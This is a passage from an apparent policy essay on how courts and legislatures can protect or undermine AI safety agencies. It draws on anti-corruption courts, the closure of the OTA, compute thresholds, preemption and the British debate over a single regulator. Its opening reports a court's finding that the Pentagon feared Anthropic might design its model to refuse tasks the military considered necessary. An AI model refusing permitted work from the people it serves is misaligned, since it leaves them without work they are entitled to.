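The court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other statute. The judges ruled two to one that there was "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might design its model to refuse tasks the military considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They did not disagree with the California ruling, but held that their statute didn't require the company to have a bad motive. Neither dispute is over. Axios'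 *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal in California, and Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case in October.

Both cases concern procurement, so they are an imperfect guide to a safety order, but they suggest that the wording of a statute can decide how much protection a company gets. If an AI law let the secretary act on any "risk", a court might uphold an order as long as somebody could describe a plausible risk. A narrower definition of risk and a duty to publish reasons would make it harder to disguise a punishment as a safety measure.

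Under strict review, a judge's mistake could let a dangerous model back into use, and an agency that fears losing may wait too long for better proof. The best compromise is probably for judges to be strict about the agency's legal powers, its motives and whether it heard the company, and more lenient about its scientific predictions. Orders that expire quickly also help, because the agency has to justify each renewal with new evidence.

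### Judges who can follow the evidence

American judges have argued for decades about how to review science they don't understand. In 1976 the appeals court in Washington upheld limits on lead in petrol by five votes to four, although nobody had proved how much harm the lead did. Judge David Bazelon thought judges without technical training should mainly check that the agency had heard all sides and explained itself. His colleague Harold Leventhal replied that judges had to learn enough of the science to tell whether the explanation made sense. Bazelon's approach is easier for a busy judge, but a developer could overwhelm such a judge with plausible arguments, and so could an agency with a weak case.

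Federal judges can appoint their own experts, though few do. In a 1993 survey by Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging, only about a fifth of judges had ever done so, many of them just once. In 1996 a judge handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review the evidence. They found no good evidence that the implants caused diseases of the immune system, which undermined many of the claims. Their work took about two years. A court reviewing a 45-day order would not have that long, so it would need experts chosen in advance. They would also need to have no ties to the developer or its rivals, which is hard to arrange in such a small field.

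Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal can include experts on its panels, because a judge or senior lawyer sits with two other members, who may be economists, accountants or business people. When a company appeals a fine under competition law, the tribunal can reconsider the whole decision and substitute its own figure, but in merger cases it only checks that the regulator acted lawfully. In November 2021 the Competition and Markets Authority ordered Meta, Facebook's owner, to sell Giphy, a library of animated images. Meta appealed, and the tribunal ruled within six months. It rejected Meta's arguments about competition but found that the authority had not shown Meta some evidence it needed to defend itself. The authority corrected this and reached the same conclusion, and Meta sold Giphy.

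A similar panel for AI could include an engineer who can read test logs. But the panel would have too few cases to fill its time, so a government would do better to add AI experts to an existing tribunal than to create a new one.

Specialist judges can also become too close to an industry. In 1910 Congress created a Commerce Court to hear challenges to the agency that regulated railroads. The court soon gained a reputation for favouring the railroads, and the Senate removed one of its judges for improper dealings with them. Congress abolished the court in 1913. Judges who serve for a few years and then return to other work would be less likely to grow too close to the industry, although they would also have less time to learn the subject.

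### Evidence the developer can't see

An order about weapons will often rest on classified tests. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned firm challenged President Obama's order to sell its wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the government should first have shown the firm the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but could keep the classified evidence secret. Judges can read secret evidence without the company present. When the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership in January 2025, it avoided the problem of secret evidence by relying only on the public record. An AI agency should try to build cases that judges can uphold on public evidence alone.

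Britain uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party. Once they have seen the evidence, they generally can't discuss the case with that party. This would be a serious handicap in an AI case, because the developer's own engineers are the people most likely to spot a flaw in a test. The advocate would at least need help from an independent engineer with clearance.

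Trade secrets are easier to manage. Courts often let a company's outside lawyers and experts see a rival's documents if they promise not to show them to the company. Agencies that withhold too much risk losing time, as in the Giphy case, where the handling of other companies' confidential information delayed the authority by several months.

Slovakia's experience suggests caution about relying on judges with security clearances. Judges of its special court for corruption and organised crime needed a clearance from a government agency. In 2009 the Constitutional Court struck down the special court, partly because the clearance requirement gave the government influence over who could be a judge. Parliament created a new court without the requirement.

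### Special courts for corruption

Countries that distrust their ordinary judges have sometimes given corruption cases to a separate court. Hong Kong didn't need one, and the OSCE attributes much of its success against corruption to a judiciary that was honest from the start. The OSCE advises countries with suspect judges to concentrate on prevention or consider special courts.

Matthew Stephenson and Sofie Arjon Schütte mapped special anti-corruption courts in 2016 and found more than two dozen by their 2022 update. Governments most often created them to speed up cases, but a special court doesn't guarantee speed. The oldest, the Sandiganbayan in the Philippines, dates from the late 1970s and has become known for cases that last many years. Stephenson and Schütte did not recommend one model because the courts differ so much, in everything from how judges are chosen to the types of case they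 hear.

Indonesia began with a single anti-corruption court, set up in Jakarta in 2004, which heard only cases brought by the KPK, the country's anti-corruption commission. Three of the five judges on each panel were lawyers and academics from outside the career judiciary. The court convicted every defendant in its first seven years. In the late 2000s, ordinary courts acquitted roughly half of the defendants in corruption cases brought by ordinary prosecutors, according to the campaign group Indonesia Corruption Watch.

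In 2006 Indonesia's Constitutional Court objected that a defendant's chances depended on who had brought the case. Parliament responded with a law that put an anti-corruption court in every province and sent all corruption cases to these courts. The government struggled to find enough good outside judges. In October 2011 the court in Bandung acquitted a mayor whom the KPK had prosecuted, though the Supreme Court later convicted him. The Jakarta court had never acquitted anyone the KPK prosecuted. In 2012 the KPK arrested two of the new judges over a bribe.

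Critics saw a decline, but the numbers are less clear. Indonesia Corruption Watch counted about 1,300 defendants in 2020, of whom the courts acquitted or released about 5%. The Jakarta court had acquitted no one, but the ordinary courts whose work the provincial courts took over had acquitted a much larger share. Simon Butt and Schütte argued in 2014 that conviction rates are a poor measure of judges because some defendants are innocent. A 100% conviction rate could mean that the judges are honest or that they fear the prosecutors.

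Ukraine took much more care over its judges. Its anti-corruption bureau, NABU, had sent ordinary courts well over 100 cases by the end of 2018, and many had barely started. The International Monetary Fund made a special court a condition of its loans, and the High Anti-Corruption Court opened in September 2019 with 38 judges. Six foreign experts had examined the candidates' honesty and sources of wealth. A candidate they challenged could continue only by winning a majority in a joint vote of the experts and Ukraine's selection commission, with support from at least three of the experts. They challenged 49 of the 113 candidates, and 42 of those dropped out.

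By its fifth anniversary the court had issued roughly 200 verdicts. Most were convictions, many through plea agreements, and the defendants included judges and members of parliament. The court is still slow with complicated cases, because well-paid lawyers can delay a trial until the time limit for prosecution runs out. But it has done far more with NABU's evidence than the ordinary courts did. The foreign experts probably deserve much of the credit, though the court also had better pay, a smaller caseload and constant attention from Ukraine's lenders.

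American and European judges are less likely to take bribes from an AI developer, so the case for a special AI court rests on knowledge and speed. Indonesia and Ukraine still offer lessons on choosing technical judges or experts. Indonesia's perfect record ended when the country needed good outsiders for more than 30 courts at once, while Ukraine needed them for only one.

### When a government abolishes the agency

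South Africa's courts have done more than most to protect an agency from politicians. The Scorpions, an elite unit of the national prosecuting authority, investigated the national police commissioner and Jacob Zuma. The governing African National Congress elected Zuma its leader in December 2007 and resolved at the same conference to close the unit. Parliament did so in 2008 and replaced it with the Hawks, a unit inside the police.

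Hugh Glenister, a businessman, sued, and in March 2011 the Constitutional Court ruled for him by five votes to four. The constitution doesn't mention an anti-corruption agency, but it requires the state to protect people's rights, and the majority reasoned that corruption undermines those rights. They used the anti-corruption treaties South Africa had signed to decide what protection required, and concluded that the state must have an independent body to fight corruption. They found that the Hawks weren't independent enough, because their members had too little job security and a committee of ministers could set their policy. The four dissenting judges thought the constitution left such choices to parliament.

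The court gave parliament 18 months to fix the law but did not bring back the Scorpions. Parliament's new version was still too weak, and in November 2014 the court struck out parts of it, including a power that let the police minister remove the head of the Hawks. The minister suspended the head, Anwa Dramat, the next month anyway. A court declared the suspension unlawful, but Dramat left in 2015 after a settlement. The minister chose a successor, Berning Ntlemeza, whom a judge had already called dishonest, and a court did not cancel the appointment until 2017. During those years, people close to Zuma, by then president, looted state companies on an enormous scale, and the Hawks did little to stop them. In 2024 parliament set up a permanent anti-corruption directorate inside the prosecuting authority, where the Scorpions had been.

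Glenister and most of the later challengers won, but each case took months or years, while the minister's choices took effect at once. The rulings forced improvements to the law and removed Ntlemeza, but they couldn't make the Hawks pursue powerful people.

Few AI safety bodies could count on even this much help. A court is unlikely to find a constitutional duty to keep an AI regulator, though treaties on AI might one day support that argument in countries whose courts read them as South Africa's did. In the United States, a court can require the president to keep running an agency that Congress has created by law. In March 2025 a federal judge stopped the administration from dismissing most of the staff of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An appeals panel lifted her order in August, and in December the full court agreed to hear the case again, so even an agency with a detailed statute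 spent most of a year unsure whether it would survive. CAISI has no statute, so if the commerce secretary closed it, a judge would have no law to hold him to.

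## What the body needs from the legislature

Judges can protect an AI safety agency only if a statute establishes it and sets its duties. A legislature has four powers, each of which can strengthen or disable the agency. It passes the founding statute, approves the agency's budget each year, can amend the law later, and can hold hearings and inquiries into the agency or AI companies.

### The founding statute

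A minister can close Britain's AI Security Institute with an announcement, but closing an agency established by statute takes a public vote in the legislature, which the government may lose. A statute can also turn some of the agency's choices into duties. American courts will rarely make an agency open a case against a company, but they can order it to take a specific step that the law requires. If the law requires officials to review every incident report within 30 days, someone with a stake in the matter can sue if they don't.

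A badly written statute can disable an agency for decades. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could require a company to test a chemical only after finding that it might be dangerous, which was hard to show without tests, or that many people came into contact with it. To restrict a chemical, the EPA also had to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would protect the public. It spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, and in 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of it, partly because the agency hadn't properly considered milder measures. The EPA almost never used the power again until Congress amended the law in 2016.

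If an AI law required evidence of danger before an agency could test a model, the agency might need the test to get that evidence. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by letting the Commission evaluate a model when it can't tell from the documents whether the developer is complying.

### Keeping the law up to date

A statute also has to define which developers it covers, and the definition may be out of date within a couple of years. Most AI laws use a threshold of training computation, but the same amount of computation produces more capable models as methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continues, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take, in t months,

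10^26 × 2^(−t/8) operations

The training compute needed to match a model at the 10^26 threshold falls below 10^25 operations after about 27 months. Ho and colleagues consider halving times from 5 to 14 months plausible for this compute, so the drop could take anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years. A law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would then miss new models as capable as the ones it covers now. That matters only if today's models at the threshold are already dangerous, but lawmakers who doubt that have little reason to regulate them at all.

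Revenue thresholds spare small companies the cost of compliance, but a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's sales. The June draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. In July they lowered this to $50 million and added a spending threshold, but a company with nothing to sell would still not need a safety framework or an auditor, however much it spent. Safe Superintelligence, for example, which a co-founder of OpenAI started in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without a product.

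Letting officials update the threshold is quicker than passing a new law. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. Congress can't copy this safeguard, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can overturn an official's decision only by passing a law. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 created a fast procedure for passing such laws, but it also bars an agency from issuing a rule similar to one struck down this way without new legislation. Rejecting a lower threshold once could therefore keep the threshold high for years.

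A review clause requires somebody to look at the law again by a set date. California's frontier AI law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature can ignore the advice. The AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. An outside auditor would be a better choice because the AI Office is part of the Commission.

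An expiry date pushes lawmakers to revisit the question, since part of the law lapses if they do nothing. The June draft would have displaced state laws on AI model development for only three years. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, defended the date as a way of "forcing Congress to remain engaged".

| Method | Example | Who has to act | Main weakness |
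|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | FRONTIER Act: 10^26 operations, which officials could only raise | Congress, to lower it | Misses capable models as training becomes more efficient |
| Delegated updating | EU AI Act: the Commission can change the 10^25 figure | The Commission | Officials may give in to lobbying or never act |
| Review clause | California: yearly recommendations on definitions | A state department, then the legislature | The legislature can ignore the advice |
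| Expiry date | June draft: preemption ends after three years | Congress, to keep it | Opponents win by delaying |

Expiry dates are a bad choice for an agency's own powers, because its opponents could end those powers by doing nothing. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed in September 2025, and in November Congress revived it for less than three months. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that a long renewal had stalled partly because of objections to a government cybersecurity agency. An expiry date does suit a restriction on the states, because they get their powers back if Congress can't agree.

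### The yearly budget

A legislature can influence an agency's work by attaching conditions to its budget as well as by cutting it. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using money for injury research to "advocate or promote gun control". It also moved $2.6 million, the amount the agency had been spending on gun injury studies, to another subject. The clause didn't forbid such studies, but officials funded very few of them for more than 20 years because they feared losing more money. A clause that barred CAISI from "promoting AI regulation" could similarly discourage officials from funding any test whose results a critic might describe that way.

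An agency may not be able to spend the money that the legislature votes for it. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* reports that the administration appears to be withholding money from several science agencies, according to groups that track research grants. Zoe Lofgren, who is due to chair the House Science Committee in January, wants to write laws that are "more prescriptive on how money is spent". Congress could require CAISI to spend a minimum amount on testing models. It shouldn't specify which tests, because CAISI might then have to spend the money on testing for outdated risks.

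### Later amendments

Indonesia's parliament took a couple of weeks to weaken its anti-corruption commission, and Ukraine's took a day. Colorado had no AI agency to weaken, but it has done something similar with an AI law. The state passed a broad AI Act in 2024. xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to give notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

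Amendments can also turn a weak agency into a strong one. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug in the United States if the FDA did not object within a set time, normally 60 days. Senator Estes Kefauver began holding hearings on the drug industry in 1959, and they led to a reform bill that was in trouble by 1962. That summer, Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The news won the bill the votes it needed, and Congress passed a version of it within months. Since then, companies have had to prove that a drug works and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Congress may get a similar chance after an AI disaster, and would use it better if a bill were already written.

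### Patrols and alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz disputed the common view that Congress neglected oversight, and distinguished two ways of doing it. In "police patrol" oversight, members inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to find out what an agency is doing, complain about it and seek a remedy, and members respond to the complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members sensibly prefer fire alarms, because patrols waste time on work that has no problems and may still miss what upsets voters, while a member who answers a complaint gets credit for solving a problem.

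That argument assumes that people harmed by a mistake will notice it. But when an AI safety agency overlooks a dangerous model, the people at risk don't know, while a developer whose safe model is wrongly delayed notices at once and has lobbyists to complain to Congress. If Congress only responds to complaints, it will therefore hear mostly that the agency is too strict.

Suppose officials have wrongly dropped 20 worrying findings. If outsiders have a 1% chance of noticing each one, the probability that anybody complains about at least one is

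1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

If a committee's staff instead examine a random tenth of all dropped findings, each of the 20 has a 10% chance of being in the sample. The staff then have about an 88% chance of finding at least one, provided they recognise it.

Legislatures can also create better ways to report danger. Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report a serious danger to the public even if the company has broken no law. If the Labor Department didn't decide a retaliation complaint within 180 days, the employee could go to federal court. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that an unfriendly administration could therefore stall a case only temporarily. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive incident reports, so officials whom the president can't dismiss would see the evidence.

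Under the bill, Congress would receive every emergency order, along with a report every six months on how the orders are used, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). These documents would help Congress catch an official who shuts down models too readily, but members would not learn from them about dangers that officials decided to ignore.

An inquiry held in private does not alert outsiders to problems. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, organised nine closed "AI Insight Forums" at which senators met technology executives and others. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the Senate never released a full record, and partly blame the secrecy for the failure of several AI bills. They had objected to the format at the time, and technology bills often fail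 after public hearings too. But a public record would at least let people check what the executives claimed in 2023 against what their companies did later.

### Overseeing secret work

Much of an AI safety agency's work on weapons and cyberattacks would be classified, so complaints from outside would be rarer still. Congress has dealt with this problem in overseeing intelligence agencies for half a century. In 1975 a Senate inquiry under Frank Church uncovered illegal spying on Americans and plots to kill foreign leaders, and each chamber then set up a permanent intelligence committee. By law, the intelligence agencies must keep both committees "fully and currently informed", including about failures. The committees have secure offices and cleared staff, and they write a yearly bill with a secret annex on what each programme may spend. The Senate committee reserves seats for members of four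 other committees with an interest in the subject, and the majority party has only one more seat than the minority.

Congress's intelligence committees can investigate an agency thoroughly when they want to. The Senate committee's staff spent years reading more than six million pages about the CIA's detention and torture of terrorism suspects, and the committee published a long summary in December 2014. During the investigation, CIA employees searched computers that the agency had set aside for the committee's staff, and the CIA's director later apologised.

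Access is of little use to members who can't interpret what they see. In 2003 the White House told Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's senior Democrat, about a secret surveillance programme but didn't let him discuss it with his staff. He wrote to the vice president that, as neither a technician nor a lawyer, he couldn't evaluate it. A briefing on a classified model test would leave most legislators in the same position. Congress could require the agency to show full results to a few cleared technical staff on the committee, and to publish at least the number of models it tested and the number it found concerning.

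The political scientist Amy Zegart argued in 2011 that intelligence oversight is weak for another reason: few voters or interest groups reward a member of Congress for mastering the subject. Voters may reward work on AI more. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in a November 2026 exit poll called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Data centers probably account for some of that, and a voter who worries about electricity bills won't necessarily care about a missed biological weapons test.

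### The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own technical experts. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), with a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. Committees asked for studies, and the office's staff of up to 200 wrote them with help from outside experts. In 1983, for instance, the office reviewed the research on lie detectors and found hardly any evidence that they worked for screening employees. Five years later Congress barred most private employers from using them that way. A similar office could tell Congress today whether a particular test of an AI model measures what the developer claims.

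Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising smaller government, and they began by cutting Congress itself. The OTA cost a little over $20 million a year. Critics thought that its studies, which often took more than a year, were too slow and that other bodies could do the work. Congress stopped its funding in 1995 without repealing the law that created it, so a statute evidently doesn't protect an agency from losing its budget. Because that law still stands, a single line in a spending bill could bring the OTA back.

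No other body took over all the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, often within days, and the National Academies of Sciences write longer studies under contract. GAO, the federal audit office, began a few technology assessments in 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019, which has since grown to more than 100 people. But GAO's head, whom the president nominates, controls the team's work, whereas members of Congress from both parties ran the OTA.

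Research on the loss of the OTA consists mostly of histories and interviews. In a 1996 book on the office, Bruce Bimber argued that it had survived by staying neutral between the parties, which also left it with few passionate defenders when the cuts came. In a 2019 study requested by Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration found gaps in the technical advice available to members. It recommended expanding GAO and the Congressional Research Service and creating a small advisory office instead of reviving the OTA. Nobody has measured how much worse laws became, and any decline could have more than one cause, because the House also cut its committee staff by about a third in 1995.

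Senators Ben Ray Luján and Thom Tillis have proposed reviving the office, partly because of AI. AI changes in months, so studies that take a year would be too slow, and a new version of the office would need permanent specialists who can also answer questions within a week.

### Which committee is in charge

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. This gives them the committee chairs and subpoena power. Passing a law is harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to agree. President Trump can also veto a bill, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes him as hostile to anything that might slow the industry. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and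 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. For the next two years, hearings and the budget are likely to give Democrats more influence than new statutes, although Trump has to sign the budget too.

The Democrats have not agreed on who should use these levers. Luján asked for a bipartisan Senate select committee in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). On 19 November Hickenlooper (2026), a senator from Colorado, wrote to both candidates for Senate leader proposing a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with AI. One of them, Chris Van Hollen, backed a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Schumer, who beat him on 1 December, hasn't taken a position. In the House, some incoming committee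 chairs have been lobbying against a select panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

The existing committees interfere with each other's work. At the start of December, House investigators interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about subjects including how restricted chips may have reached China. The Republican majority left the Intelligence Committee out of the interview. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that its regular briefings made it "uniquely positioned" to question Huang (Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). An agency that answers to many committees also spends its time preparing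 for them. In 2004 the commission on the September 11 attacks counted 88 committees and subcommittees with some authority over the Department of Homeland Security.

The history of nuclear power suggests caution about giving one committee sole control over AI bills. From 1946, a single Joint Committee on Atomic Energy controlled nearly all nuclear legislation. Its members knew the subject well and had a legal right to full information, but they became enthusiastic promoters of nuclear power, and no other committee was in a position to object. Congress abolished the committee in 1977. A select committee on AI with subpoena power and its own technical staff, but without sole control over bills, would bring most of the same benefits and leave other committees free to disagree. Select committees can be short-lived, though. The House created one on global warming in 2007, and a new majority closed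 it four years later.

### One draft, 11 bills

Committee boundaries have already affected how AI legislation is written. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June, covered so much that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it. Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills, each covering all or part of one committee's subject. The bills that went to the Science Committee cleared it in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena reported. Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December.

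Smaller bills are easier to pass, but the easy ones can pass without the difficult ones. The split also divided the agency's planned duties. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, CAISI would both test models and license the private verifiers under the June draft. The Science Committee's bill now gives the testing to CAISI, while the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, gives the licensing to a separate official in the same department. If only the Science Committee's bill passes, the United States will have a testing institute established in statute but still no federal supervisor.

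Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligent AI would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. That would give developers a strong reason to want an agency quickly, although they might settle for a weak one. The bill has little chance of becoming law while Trump can veto it.

### The argument over preemption

Preemption has divided supporters of AI regulation more than any other part of these bills. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The FRONTIER Act's July text would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for transparency about severe risks, outside audits and incident reporting.

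The best case for preemption is that a frontier model is one product for the whole country. In Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warns that states may define the same product differently or impose conflicting rules, and that small companies would suffer most. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the association's own assumptions.

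The states' best argument is that they have passed laws on frontier AI and Congress hasn't. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, wrote a bill in 2026 that would have required safety plans and incident reports. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the June draft. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said in December. State attorneys general are also a backup if a president dismisses the head of the federal agency or cuts its staff.

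Conflicting state laws on frontier models probably do little harm. The duties in California, New York and Illinois fall on a few rich companies, and the June draft's sponsors thought those laws good enough to turn into a national standard. Most of the 131 laws that CCIA counted deal with other uses of AI. National action matters more in an emergency, since no single state can stop a model everywhere. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and keep matters such as child safety and fraud for the states.

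Trahan's revision of 19 November would make the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws remain in force. Somebody would have to decide which laws are stricter. If a state required incident reports within 24 hours instead of 72 but covered fewer kinds of incident, the state and the federal government could each claim to have the more protective law. Congress could list the state laws that remain in force, or let the federal agency decide and the courts review its decisions.

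Congress would also have to decide when a federal floor displaces weaker state laws. The FRONTIER Act gives the new under secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and a new office may well miss that deadline. If the weaker state laws stopped applying on the day the bill passed, developers in those states might have no working rules for a year or more. Congress could avoid this by displacing state law only once the federal requirements are in force.

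### Britain's single regulator

In Britain the dispute is over whether to have a statutory body at all. On 14 September 2026 Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but nobody coordinates them. The chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The new body could test systems before release and withdraw risky ones. The committee also wanted to put the AI Security Institute on a statutory basis.

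Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that one regulator for every sector might lack the specialist knowledge to understand how hospitals or law firms use AI. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that current legislation could cope with AI's risks to privacy (Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*). The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and remedies for individuals, which would bring a regulator thousands of complaints a year. Testing for biological weapons brings none, so a single regulator that set its priorities by complaints would neglect it. Giving severe risks a separate division with its own budget would reduce that danger.

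The government has replied without committing to an AI bill, a statutory regulator or a statute for the institute, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. It will keep the present rules under review. A British committee can demand evidence and expect an answer, but the government controls most of the House of Commons' time for new laws.

Hearings have had slightly more effect. At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up mostly of the chairs of other committees. He warned that AI might soon develop with little human involvement, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair (10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*). He also offered developers the institute's help with independent evaluation of their models, which they can still decline.
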